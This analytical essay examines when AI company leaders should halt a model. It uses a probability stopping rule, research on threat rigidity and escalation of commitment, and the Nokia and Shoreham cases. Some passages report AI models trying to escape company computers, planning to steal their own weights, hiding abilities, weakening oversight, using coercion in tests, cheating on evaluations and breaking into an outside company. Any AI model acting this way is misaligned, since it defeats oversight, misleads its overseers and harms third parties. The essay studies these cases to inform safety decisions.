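Before any alarm, carrying on is right because the expected loss is $100 million and stopping would cost $200 million. A leader who follows the formula stops at the first alarm, while one who waits until danger is more likely than not carries on until the third. By then the expected loss from carrying on is about fifty times the cost of stopping, and the recovery window may have closed. Waiting for a probability above 50% makes sense only if the disaster would cost at most twice as much as stopping, and few people would put the cost of a disaster from a dangerous AI model that low.

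Another leader looks at each alarm separately, finds a harmless explanation for it, goes back to 0.5%, and so never stops. Each explanation may be plausible, but the 10% rate of false alarms already allows for harmless explanations, so using one to cancel the alarm counts it twice. A leader may lower p if an investigation finds something new, for instance that the detector was broken, but not just because it could have been.

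In this example, a leader who stops at the first alarm will usually have stopped a safe model. Among 1,000 such projects, five would be dangerous, and the alarm would sound in three of those and in about 100 of the safe ones. Stopping all 103 would cost about $21 billion and avoid losses of $60 billion, so the policy saves money overall even though about 97% of the stops are unnecessary. Staff and investors would see a long run of false alarms, so the leader would need to explain the reasoning in advance.

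Stopping need not be permanent, because a clean test, one that raises no alarm, is also evidence. Tests come back clean in 40% of dangerous cases and 90% of safe ones. If one alarm has sounded and a new independent test is clean, p falls only to 1.3%, which is still above the threshold. A second clean test lowers p to 0.6%, and the leader can then reasonably restart.

The formula also defines the burden of proof more exactly. If leaders continue until someone shows that danger is likely, they in effect set the threshold at 50% or higher, regardless of C and L. If they stop until someone shows that continuing is safe, they require evidence that p is below C/L. The difference matters most when there is little evidence, as was the case for the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing.

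### False alarms, linked signals and disputed losses

Leaders can have good reasons to disregard an alarm. If this one sounded in half of all safe cases, a single alarm would raise p only from 0.5% to 0.6%, and p would pass the threshold only after four alarms. A leader who says that such alarms happen all the time may therefore be right, but should be able to say how often they happen in safe cases. AI companies seldom know this. To find out, they would have to count alarms in systems that later proved harmless, but a model that has done no damage so far may still be unsafe.

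Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this problem into a general objection to relying on warning signs in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They use the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Sensors on the hull were supposed to give warning before it failed. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. A few more deep dives went well, but in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that measurements are of little use without a theory of which readings are dangerous, and that nobody has such a theory for AI.

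They are right that nobody can know the 60% and the 10% in the example without some theory. But ignorance is a poor reason to ignore an alarm, as OceanGate did. A company that can't interpret its instruments can still decide beforehand which readings will make it stop and investigate.

It is also hard to tell whether alarms are independent. The same harmless oddity may set off two detectors that look at the same log. If the second alarm always follows the first, p stays at 2.9%. If it follows in 80% of dangerous cases and 50% of safe ones, two alarms raise p to only 4.6%, compared with 15% if they were independent. The best defence of a leader who gives the same explanation for several warnings is that a single flaw in a test can produce many. But an explanation that covers them all is usually worth checking properly, because a single experiment may decide how to interpret the whole series.

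People may also start from different probabilities. A sceptic who starts at 0.05%, a tenth of the figure in the example, reaches only 0.3% after one alarm and 1.8% after two. If the alarms are independent, the sceptic should stop just one alarm later than everyone else. So an honest disagreement about the prior can excuse some delay, but not carrying on however many alarms sound.

People disagree more deeply about the value of L. If L is $2 billion, the threshold rises to 10% and the leader stops at the second alarm. If L is $2 trillion, the threshold is 0.01%. The initial 0.5% is already far above that, so the company should not have started the run without stronger safeguards. People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone put L higher still, and will think a company reckless even if they agree with its leaders about what every signal means.

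Companies also have reasons to use a low L. They would pay C themselves, while most of the harm in L might fall on outsiders. They may also argue that stopping would avoid little harm because a rival would build the same model. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway, L falls to $4 billion and the threshold rises to 5%, which takes two alarms to reach. Even this fairly strong form of the argument delays the stop by only one alarm in this example, but leaders who believe that stopping avoids no harm will never have a reason to stop.

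These figures are invented, and nobody can measure p for a new model to a tenth of a percent. The calculation is more useful for checking whether leaders are consistent. If they write down C, L and their starting estimate before the first alarm, others can later judge whether the leaders changed their minds because of evidence or because stopping had become inconvenient.

### Would catching a model in the act be enough?

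In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that one sufficiently clear incident would end such arguments, though many people who work on AI safety have hoped it would. He imagined a company whose models already do nearly all of its research. The company catches a model trying to hack its way out of the company's computers, and staff conclude from the logs that the attempt was genuine.

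Shlegeris expected them to have trouble persuading anyone else. Sceptics would say that models do strange things all the time and that this was a single case. They might add that a model trained on human writing could have been acting out a science-fiction story. Withdrawing the model would mean giving up an enormous amount of work and perhaps falling behind competitors. The company might well fix the weakness the model had used and keep running the model. In the formula, C would be huge, and p would rise less than people expect because sceptics start with a low estimate and believe false alarms are common.

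If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* claims that this has already happened. When companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, it says, they "found reasons to dismiss each incident", saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or had behaved this way only because the test was contrived. The passage does not name a company or quote a decision, so readers cannot tell from it how carefully anyone considered these explanations.

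Some of the explanations are probably correct. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno notes that models have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight and used coercion in staged tests, but that no study has shown a released model with lasting aims opposed to human safety. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that current models mainly try to look successful at their tasks, but does not think this amounts to deliberate sabotage or a coherent set of hostile goals. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers who dismiss a sign as unreal "might even be right most of the time", but reply that this is not good enough if a single error is fatal, which is an argument about L rather than p.

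A milder explanation may still leave a serious problem. Pan discusses cyber incidents in which agents may have believed that their targets were simulated or that they had permission to attack them. Pan doubts that the agents honestly believed this, because earlier models had repeatedly voiced similar false beliefs when doing so helped them appear to succeed at a task. If Pan is right, "it thought it was a test" describes how the misbehaviour comes about, and is no reason to ignore it. Pan is unsure whether such beliefs could lead models to do something much worse in similar settings.

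The events of 2026 support part of these predictions. OpenAI carried on after the signs of May and June, much as Shlegeris and the book's online material would suggest. But it withdrew the model behind the Hugging Face attack in July, and the September pause followed a much smaller incident. The claim that companies dismiss every incident is therefore too strong.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a model in July was an easier test of Shlegeris' prediction than the scenario he described. It was a research model with no customers, and the company had others to work with. Its agents were trying to cheat on an evaluation, and nothing published shows that they wanted to escape from human control. OpenAI also withdrew the model only after an outside company had suffered a break-in, when it could no longer deny the harm. In Shlegeris' scenario, the company would have to give up the model that does most of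 its research, based on evidence that only its own staff had seen. No developer is publicly known to have faced that choice. OpenAI's decisions show that a company will withdraw a model when C is fairly low and p is hard to dispute, but they are little evidence of what it would do if C were a hundred times higher.

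## Threat rigidity: why organizations under threat fall back on habit

The stopping rule, p > C/L, assumes that leaders keep weighing evidence as a danger grows. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that danger tends to make people worse at this, a pattern they called threat rigidity. Under threat, people and organizations use less information, give control to fewer people and do what they have practised most.

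### The thesis

Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, define a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people perceive coming harm to their vital interests. The theory therefore makes no prediction about an organization in grave danger if no one in it feels threatened.

Staw and colleagues expected people who feel threatened to narrow their attention and use fewer sources of information. They also expected control to tighten, with decisions moving up the hierarchy and fewer people influencing them. With less information and fewer people able to suggest alternatives, the organization would fall back on its best-learned response. They proposed that the same thing happens in individuals, groups and whole organizations.

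Suppose a shop that has always competed on price starts to lose customers. If a cheaper shop has opened across the street, cutting prices is probably right, and the owner gains by doing it quickly. If the customers have started buying online, the same price cuts use up money the owner needs for trying something else. Staw and colleagues argued more generally that a response that worked before may be exactly right when conditions change gradually, but makes the threat worse when they change radically. Rigidity could therefore raise an organization's chances of survival as well as its chances of extinction. According to Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), later writers have mainly linked the term with bad outcomes, which Staw and colleagues did not intend.

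Staw and colleagues also predicted that a group will close ranks, support its leaders and ignore dissent if it blames the threat on something outside itself and thinks it can win. If it blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predicted that the group will become less united, its leaders will become less secure, and its members will speak up.

This led them to reinterpret groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's name for the way close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Every case from which Janis built his theory involved an external threat, so the groups may have suppressed doubts because of the threat rather than their closeness. A later simulation of conflict between groups, *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, partly supports both explanations. Groups solved problems less well after a large rise in perceived threat,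 whether their cohesion was stable or rising. But groups with high and rising cohesion got worse regardless of how much the threat had risen.

Staw and colleagues combined experiments on individuals under stress, largely from the 1940s and 1950s, with research on conformity in groups and studies of organizations in crisis. They collected no new data. Experiments showing that frightened people overlook things are weak evidence about how a board of directors behaves. The earlier researchers had also meant somewhat different things by "threat" and "control", and Staw and colleagues conceded that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

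### What the tests found

In 1985 Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly published an early direct test of the theory, *Group Decision Making Under Threat*. Teams of business students ran companies in a management simulation called the Tycoon game. The theory predicts that groups under threat use less information and concentrate control. When their companies were threatened, the teams did use less information, but control did not become more concentrated. The student teams may have had too little hierarchy for decisions to move up. If not, one of the two steps between threat and habit is weaker than the theory requires.

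In the small-group experiments in *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991), by contrast, leaders as well as members became more receptive to information from others when under stress. But stress differs somewhat from threat, and the three studies in *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* suggest that the difference matters. In those studies, people who felt threatened by a disagreement in their group held more firmly to their first opinions and handled information with more bias than people who saw the disagreement as a challenge.

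*Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, Clark Gilbert's 2005 field study, examined how eight newspapers responded to the internet. It distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change where the money goes, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how people use it. The newspapers invested little online until managers came to see the internet as a threat to their business. They then spent much more, so the threat overcame resource rigidity, but it also made their routines more rigid. Senior managers made more of the decisions, staff experimented less, and the new websites largely reproduced the printed paper. Newspapers that gave the online business a separate unit, with some influence from outsiders, found it easier to do something different.

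A company can therefore double its spending after a scare and still be doing what it always did. Asija and Ringov's *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* reports a related effect in research departments, using a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events determine which firms face a threat. Firms in danger of losing knowledge could become more rigid in their research, though under some conditions they remained adaptable.

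After more than forty years of research, the evidence on threat rigidity is still hard to combine. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* (*Journal of Management*, 2025) and concluded that, despite the theory's popularity, researchers had not kept to its assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop it. They want future studies to specify which threats produce rigidity, examine when rigidity is appropriate, and follow its effects over time.

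Vuori and Huy (2016) object in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* that researchers testing the theory on organizations have inferred threat from figures such as return on assets, without finding out whether anyone inside felt threatened. A company that becomes cautious after its profits fall fits threat rigidity, but it may simply be short of money.

### The opposite prediction

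Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts instead that people take more risks when they face a loss. They judge gains and losses against a reference point, such as what they already have. In one experiment, people chose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000.

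Research on companies that miss their targets supports the same conclusion. In the behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, managers who miss a target search for a solution, and search more widely if the obvious ones fail. If the theory is right, an AI company that fell behind its rivals would be more likely to try something new.

De Schryver argues in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories* that the debate between this theory and threat rigidity persists because most studies have looked only at risk-taking, which is rare in hard times, and neglected cautious behavior, which is far more common. In a bad year, a company might make one daring acquisition while nearly everyone in it worked as before, so either side could cite it as evidence.

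One way to reconcile the predictions is by what managers fear losing. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, expect managers to take risks when they may lose resources, such as money, and can see their options fairly clearly. They expect managers to stick to accepted practice when those managers no longer understand how their actions affect what happens and so fear losing control. For example, a university at risk of losing funds adopted new budgeting practices, while activist organizations trying to keep control took on the structures their constituents expected.

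Managers who see a threat to their resources often see a threat to their control as well. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.56 between the two, so one accounts for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the other. Some managers evidently worry about money while feeling in control, or the reverse. When managers cannot tell which threat they face, George and colleagues expect them to hedge by taking a symbolic action to address one and a practical action to address the other.

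George and colleagues offer arguments and examples but no new data. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber had tested a similar distinction in 2001, in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*. They found that threats had the effects they expected from the literature, but opportunities did not. This gives some support to the part of George and colleagues' scheme that applies to warnings.

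How close an organization is to failure may also matter. In 1992 James March and Zur Shapira proposed that managers gamble when they focus on reaching a target and become cautious when they focus on the point at which the organization would fail. Both theories can apparently be right about the same company, since managers at Gilbert's newspapers took a financial risk and then ran the new venture by habit.

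### How Nokia lost the smartphone market

At the end of 2007, half of all smartphones sold worldwide were Nokias. Apple, which had launched the iPhone that year, had about 5% of the market. By 2010 Nokia's share had fallen to 34%, and in 2013 Microsoft bought its phone business. To study these years, Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with top managers, including the former chief executive, and with middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

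Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch and had good specifications for it. A colleague recalled that the chief executive brought up touch screens at every meeting of the executive group. One top manager said that learning which operating system Apple would use "made my hair stand on end". Top managers were afraid of competitors and of investors, who might punish a single bad quarter.

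Most middle managers, by contrast, thought Nokia's phones were better than Apple's. They were afraid of their superiors and of colleagues in other units. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, was known for shouting at people, and another executive once pounded a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off. Many middle managers also felt they had nowhere better to go, because Finland had few other technology companies of Nokia's standing.

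Each group's fear made the other's worse. Top managers demanded touch-screen phones faster, and middle managers agreed to deadlines they did not believe in. When one refused, someone else promised the work, and he lost some of his responsibilities. People hid delays. One manager said a supervisor had ordered changes to the data points on a chart to make progress look better to senior executives. Another said he kept quiet about a deadline because the thought of objecting "made my heart race".

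Nokia's top managers had little expertise in software and could not tell from a demonstration how much work remained. One recalled that phones were always said to be a month or two from completion but came out a year or two late. Because the phones seemed nearly ready, nobody started improvements that would have taken six months. Nokia kept releasing new models and gave its programmers too little time to modernize the operating system. In 2009 it launched the N97 to beat the iPhone, and one top manager said anyone who used the N97 could see that it "simply did not work".

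Vuori and Huy reject threat rigidity as the explanation for Nokia's behavior and call the theory's mechanisms largely speculative. From outside, Nokia does look like a case of it, because the company kept producing one phone after another when a new kind of competitor appeared. But the theory assumes that the whole organization sees a threat in much the same way, and Nokia's middle managers hardly worried about Apple. It also assumes that leaders under threat think more narrowly, whereas Vuori and Huy found that Nokia's top managers had made reasonable decisions based on reports that the current plan was working.

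Their own evidence gives the theory somewhat more support. Top managers preferred younger people with a can-do attitude and sidelined those who brought bad news, and so relied on fewer sources. One top manager admitted believing that Nokia could develop the software partly because the alternative was "horrible". Fear therefore affected what leaders were willing to hear as well as what others told them.

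The interviews took place between November 2012 and February 2014, when the outcome was already known. Some interviewees may also have found it easier to admit fear than poor work. Vuori and Huy checked memories against internal documents, and found complaints about a climate of fear in books and press articles written at the time. They also sent their findings to 331 managers from the period. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 confirmed the main points.

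A study of one company cannot show how Nokia would have done if its managers had been less afraid. Samsung was apparently the only established phone maker to prosper after the iPhone appeared, so other companies lost ground too, presumably without a chairman like Nokia's. Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause. Their evidence is stronger on why Nokia's leaders were so badly informed than on whether better information would have saved its phone business.

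Nokia also changed radically under great pressure when it moved from phones to network equipment. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, attribute this partly to other people in the company, who helped top managers contain their first emotional reactions. Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* describes the board's part, drawing on 120 interviews, nine of them with board members. The board set new rules for discussion with top managers and had many options drawn up so that nobody became too attached to the existing strategy. It also pushed top managers to look at data that conflicted with their instincts. If this account is right, frightened leaders can still change direction, at least when their board knows how to handle them.

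### What this predicts for an AI company

None of these researchers studied an AI company, so applying their work to one is an inference. The prediction depends on what leaders feel threatened by and what their company usually does.

A rival with a better model threatens a company's revenue and its investors' confidence. These threats resemble the losses in prospect theory, so leaders might gamble by cutting safety tests short to release a model sooner. But threat rigidity can lead to the same forecast, because technology companies are well practiced at releasing products. A hurried release would therefore be poor evidence for either theory.

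A model that gets out of its sandbox directly threatens leaders' control, so George and colleagues would expect them to fall back on accepted practice. For software engineers, this usually means finding the hole, patching it and starting again. That works well for an ordinary software fault, but if the model will look for another hole, the company is in the situation where Staw and colleagues expected habit to do harm.

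However, the company built the model, so leaders and staff may see the escape as their own failure. If they do, they may argue more openly, since Staw and colleagues expected threats from within to loosen control. A lawsuit or a hostile press campaign comes from outside, and leaders may well think they can beat it, so leaders and staff are more likely to unite against it. A discussion of what a model did may then turn into a defence of the company, and employees with doubts about the model may seem disloyal.

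OpenAI's repair and restart in early July 2026 looks like habitual patching. It is weak evidence of threat rigidity, because people also follow habits when they are calm, and the responders seem to have thought they were dealing with only a compromised server. After 19 July the threat was obvious, and OpenAI did several things the theory would not predict. It withdrew a model and let in outside investigators, who brought in more information. The August rule on pausing after the most serious alarms also gave an important decision to people well below the top of the company.

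OpenAI's heavy spending on monitoring is harder to interpret. In Gilbert's terms, it shows that the company moved resources, but not whether its routines changed. That depends, for example, on whether research leads now plan runs differently or plan the same runs and add a monitor.

Nokia's experience suggests that fear of a rival could also damage the information leaders get about safety. Executives afraid of falling behind may press for an earlier release, and staff afraid of those executives may promise to finish the safety tests in time. Leaders of AI companies often know their technology much better than Nokia's did, which should make them harder to mislead. Vuori and Huy also thought such fear might do less damage where managers can easily see how the work is going, or where mistakes have immediate consequences. But even an expert cannot tell from a demonstration whether a model will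 behave when nobody is watching, and a mistaken report about it may do no visible harm for months.

Stopping can also become a habit. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and stopped again in September, and people who have practised stopping may do it more readily under pressure. Threat rigidity would then improve safety, provided that stopping was the right response. Stopping would do little good if someone had already copied the model's weights.

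Having two theories and several ways of choosing between them makes it easy to explain any decision afterwards. A fair test would have to establish what leaders feared and what their company normally did before looking at how they responded. Evidence against threat rigidity would be leaders who privately called a model a grave threat, then consulted more people than usual, left decisions to those nearest the evidence and chose a response they had never practised. Several such cases would be a serious problem for the theory, though a single one might be an exception.

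The theory would also be weaker if companies patched the problem and carried on just as often after incidents that alarmed nobody, because habit alone would then explain their behaviour. The best evidence of whether people felt threatened would be messages and meeting minutes from the days after an incident, since their memories of what they feared may change once they know how things turned out.

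## Escalation of commitment: why leaders invest more in a failing course

Leaders may also continue on a course because they chose it and have already invested heavily in it. Escalation of commitment means investing more in a chosen course after evidence that it is failing. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Kelly and Milkman apply the term when objective evidence suggests that continuing is unwise. Without that condition, the term would cover many sensible decisions, because a project can go badly and still be worth finishing.

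Suppose a company has spent $9 billion on a project and needs another $1 billion to finish it. The $9 billion is a sunk cost, which the company cannot recover whatever it does. If the finished result will be worth $0.8 billion, the company should stop, since finishing would raise its total loss from $9 billion to $9.2 billion. If the result will be worth $1.5 billion, it should finish and cut the loss to $8.5 billion. The last $1 billion is well spent in that case, even though an outsider who sees $10 billion spent on something worth $1.5 billion may call it escalation.

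The same reasoning applies to the stopping rule, p > C/L. C includes only what a company would lose from now on by stopping, so it excludes money already spent on a model.

### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw, who later helped develop the theory of threat rigidity, published the first experiment on escalation, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in 1976. Students played a senior executive at a company with falling earnings. They read ten years of sales and profit figures for its two divisions, consumer products and industrial products, and chose one to receive an extra $10 million for research and development. Then, five years later in the story, they divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

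Staw divided the students into four groups by varying who made the first choice and how it turned out. Some students made the choice themselves, while others learned that somebody else at the company had made it. Within each of these groups, some read that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other division's losses grew, and the rest read the reverse.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports results for 119 students who had chosen a division themselves and then decided how much new money to give it. Those whose division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the money, or about $13 million, while those whose division had done well gave it only 46.0%, or $9.2 million. Students who had inherited the choice showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Students therefore seemed most willing to support a division when they had picked it themselves and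 it was losing money.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition that had produced the most escalation, in which people were responsible for a choice that turned out badly. They found no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the 96 subjects put an average of 46% of the money back into the failing division.

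Armstrong and colleagues expected the effect to appear in marketing too. Staw gave them his original materials, and they changed the decision from research spending to advertising or product design. They tested 365 students, all of whom made the first choice themselves. The results covered five years in some versions and five quarters in others, because people might reasonably give a long-term investment more time. The table shows the share of the new money that went to the division a student had first chosen.

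| Decision | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (Staw) | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, years, first experiment | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, years, second experiment | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, quarters, second experiment | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, years, third experiment | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, quarters, third experiment | 58.1% | 54.2% |
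| Product design, years | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, quarters | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Students put more into their choice after bad results in only two of the seven new comparisons, and chance could easily explain both differences. The groups had 11 to 41 members, so any one comparison could have missed a modest effect. But the averages across all seven were 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones, which doesn't show the gap Staw found.

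Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), reran all four of Staw's groups in Polish with 365 people. Participants put somewhat more money into divisions that were doing well, and it made no difference who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, the researchers did not ask those who made the first choice to justify it briefly, and writing a justification might itself make people feel committed. This omission probably does not explain why they found no escalation, since Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and found none either.

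Other results are more favourable. Białek and colleagues cite one experiment with simulated managerial decisions that found escalation, and another that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. The most recent test, the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports "partial support" for Staw's findings. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one mixed result and one failure, but its record starts in 2021, so it omits the earlier failures. The effect may be real in some settings, but its presence in textbooks is not enough reason to assume that an executive will show it.

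### Proposed causes

Staw and Jerry Ross later sorted the possible causes of escalation into four groups: project, psychological, social and organizational (Rice, 2010, *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour*). Project causes are features of the venture, such as a long delay before any return. Researchers have argued most about explanations in the other three groups.

Staw's own explanation was that people want to believe they decide well, and when a choice turns out badly, investing more gives it a chance to come right. In experiments by Schultze (2012), people who had started a course of action judged later information in a way that favoured reinvesting. This bias accounted for part of the reason that responsibility for the original decision led people to invest more. So a leader may read every report on a project and still judge it too favourably.

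UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions* reports evidence from real companies. The researcher Guenzel found that what companies had paid for acquisitions distorted their later decisions, mainly while the chief executive who had made the deal was still in office. Guenzel describes the attitude as "I throw good money after my own bad money." This is better evidence than a classroom exercise because the money was real. The finding also fits self-justification better than a general reluctance to waste money, because a successor would presumably share that reluctance.

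But responsibility cannot fully explain escalation. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (Schoorman and Holahan, 1996) tested 257 undergraduates and found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, though neither was necessary for it.

Some people stick with a choice because of the money or effort they have already put into it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered them a clearly better one. Most switched, but 23% kept the lottery they had earned. About a third of this effect came from people valuing things more once they own them, and the rest seemed to come from attachment to the effort they had put in. An executive in the American nuclear industry once proposed exploiting this attachment by getting plants well under way before opponents noticed, because he thought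 nobody sensible would abandon a $2.5 billion construction project.

The social explanation is that managers continue a project to save face, since stopping it would admit to others that starting it was a mistake. In an accounting paper, Kanodia (1989) explained escalation by managers' concern for their reputation when they know things about a project that others do not. Such a manager may be thinking clearly, because continuing can help someone whose next job depends on never having had a visible failure, even though it harms the company.

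Organizational causes of escalation are ties to a project that outlast any one manager. Departments form around the project, suppliers and lenders plan on it, and the company's public identity may come to depend on it. These ties are hard to reproduce in classroom experiments with students.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years. It pools the results of many studies to measure how closely each proposed cause is associated with further investment. But many of the original tasks had no right answer, so the pooled results cannot show that investing more in those tasks was a mistake.

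### Bowen's objection

In *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action* and an article of the same year, Michael Bowen (1987) examined whether people who recommit resources are making errors or facing real dilemmas. His main objection was that the feedback in these experiments was equivocal, meaning that a sensible person could read it either way, so continuing was not necessarily an error.

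In Staw's task, for example, students needed to know what each division would earn from the next dollar to choose well, but they had only past sales and profits. One student might think that the weaker division needed the money more, or that research takes longer than five years to pay off, while another might prefer to fund the stronger division. Nobody could show that either was wrong. Staw told the students that they had enough information, but 61% of students in a product-design experiment by Armstrong and colleagues said more would have been desirable.

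Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a computer model of a decision-maker who repeatedly recommits resources. The model produced what looked like escalation even though the decisions contained no errors, so rising spending alone does not show that anyone was biased.

Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) tested Bowen's idea directly. Their subjects had several chances to spend money on marketing a software product. In the first phase, some received clear feedback and others equivocal feedback. In the second phase, everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with equivocal feedback escalated.

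This matters for AI companies because most of the warnings they receive are ambiguous. By Bowen's argument, leaders who carry on despite such warnings are not irrational simply for doing so. But Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger's result suggests that people used to ambiguous news may persist when the news becomes plainly bad.

The objection is also weaker when one mistake would do far more harm than the other. A student who backed the wrong division lost roughly the difference between two investments. If an AI company wrongly continues, the loss may far exceed the loss from stopping, and under the stopping rule even equivocal evidence can then justify stopping.

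### The Shoreham nuclear plant

Meyer (2012) points out in *Early termination of failing projects* that most experiments describe a simple project at a single moment. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) examines escalation in an organization, the Long Island Lighting Company, which decided to build and operate a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York. The company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of about $75 million. It eventually spent more than $5 billion, and the plant never went into commercial operation.

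The company's reasons for continuing changed over those years. In the 1960s demand for electricity was growing fast and nuclear power seemed likely to be cheap. After the oil shock of 1973 the plant was also a way to escape the company's heavy dependence on oil. Meanwhile construction ran late, and regulators demanded more safety work, especially after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. By the early 1980s the company had spent so much on Shoreham that abandoning it might bankrupt the company, since the state's regulators might not let it charge customers for a plant that produced nothing.

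The reasons for the plant shifted from the benefits of having it to the harm of giving it up. That shift looks like self-justification, but it can also be correct reasoning. As a plant nears completion, the cost of finishing it shrinks while the value of a working plant stays much the same. The company was in the same position as the firm that has spent $9 billion and needs $1 billion more, so whether to continue depended on what a finished Shoreham would be worth.

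In 1983 Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded that residents could not evacuate safely after an accident, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. Under rules introduced after Three Mile Island, the plant needed a workable emergency plan before it could run at full power. The company nevertheless continued for another six years, most of them under William Catacosinos, who became chairman in 1984. He had sat on the board but had not started the project, so a wish to defend the original decision at most partly explains why he continued.

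The company abandoned the plant in a 1989 settlement with the state. It agreed to hand the plant to a public authority for one dollar, and in return the state supported electricity price increases that let the company recover much of its investment. That spring federal regulators granted the full-power licence the company had sought for years, but the plant stayed shut. The company had kept going through years of bad news about the plant, and it left when others, mainly its customers, took over much of the cost of leaving.

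A single case cannot show how much of the delay came from bias. The managers may have kept hoping for a licence longer than the evidence justified. They may also have judged correctly that, until the state offered better terms, a small chance of opening was better for shareholders than certain ruin.

### Founders and their original thesis

Some of the conditions for escalation are present at AI companies. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman helped found OpenAI, and Dario Amodei left it to co-found Anthropic. Both companies began with the belief that powerful AI was coming and that people who took its dangers seriously should be among those building it. One alarming log casts doubt on a model, but a long series of warnings that staff cannot explain would cast doubt on that belief, and so on the founders' reason for starting the company.

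If Guenzel's finding carries over, founders should be slower than successors to accept such evidence. If Schultze's finding does, founders may read the same safety report as their critics and sincerely find it more reassuring. Both are inferences from other settings, and founders may have good reasons for their views. The obvious remedy is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) found conditional support for this in a working organization, although a bank's attempts to curb escalation in its lending had some unintended effects.

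A more basic difficulty in applying the experiments to AI is that the bad news is different. In Staw's task, it meant that the chosen division was losing money, whereas a warning sign at an AI company often arrives together with commercial success. The ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems makes a model dangerous, and may also make it very valuable to customers. Leaders who continue after such a result may be investing in a successful product without considering the danger. That could be a serious mistake, but it would not be escalation.

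The clearest sign of escalation would be leaders investing more in a programme after a warning than they would have without it. Continuing at the same pace is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 count against any claim that its leaders could not stop work they had started.

### Spending commitments as a reason to continue

AI companies also have financial obligations that would give their leaders a reason to continue even if they were unbiased. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, though Anthropic's revenue has been growing quickly.

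If a binding contract obliges a company to make future payments even if it stops a project, stopping saves less money than it otherwise would. People sometimes call such commitments sunk costs, but a sunk cost is money the company has already spent, which it should ignore when deciding whether to continue.

In the earlier example, the company needed $1 billion to finish a result worth $0.8 billion, so it was right to stop. Now suppose its contracts oblige it to pay $0.3 billion of that $1 billion even if it cancels. Stopping then saves only $0.7 billion and gives up a result worth $0.8 billion, so finishing is the better choice, regardless of the $9 billion already spent.

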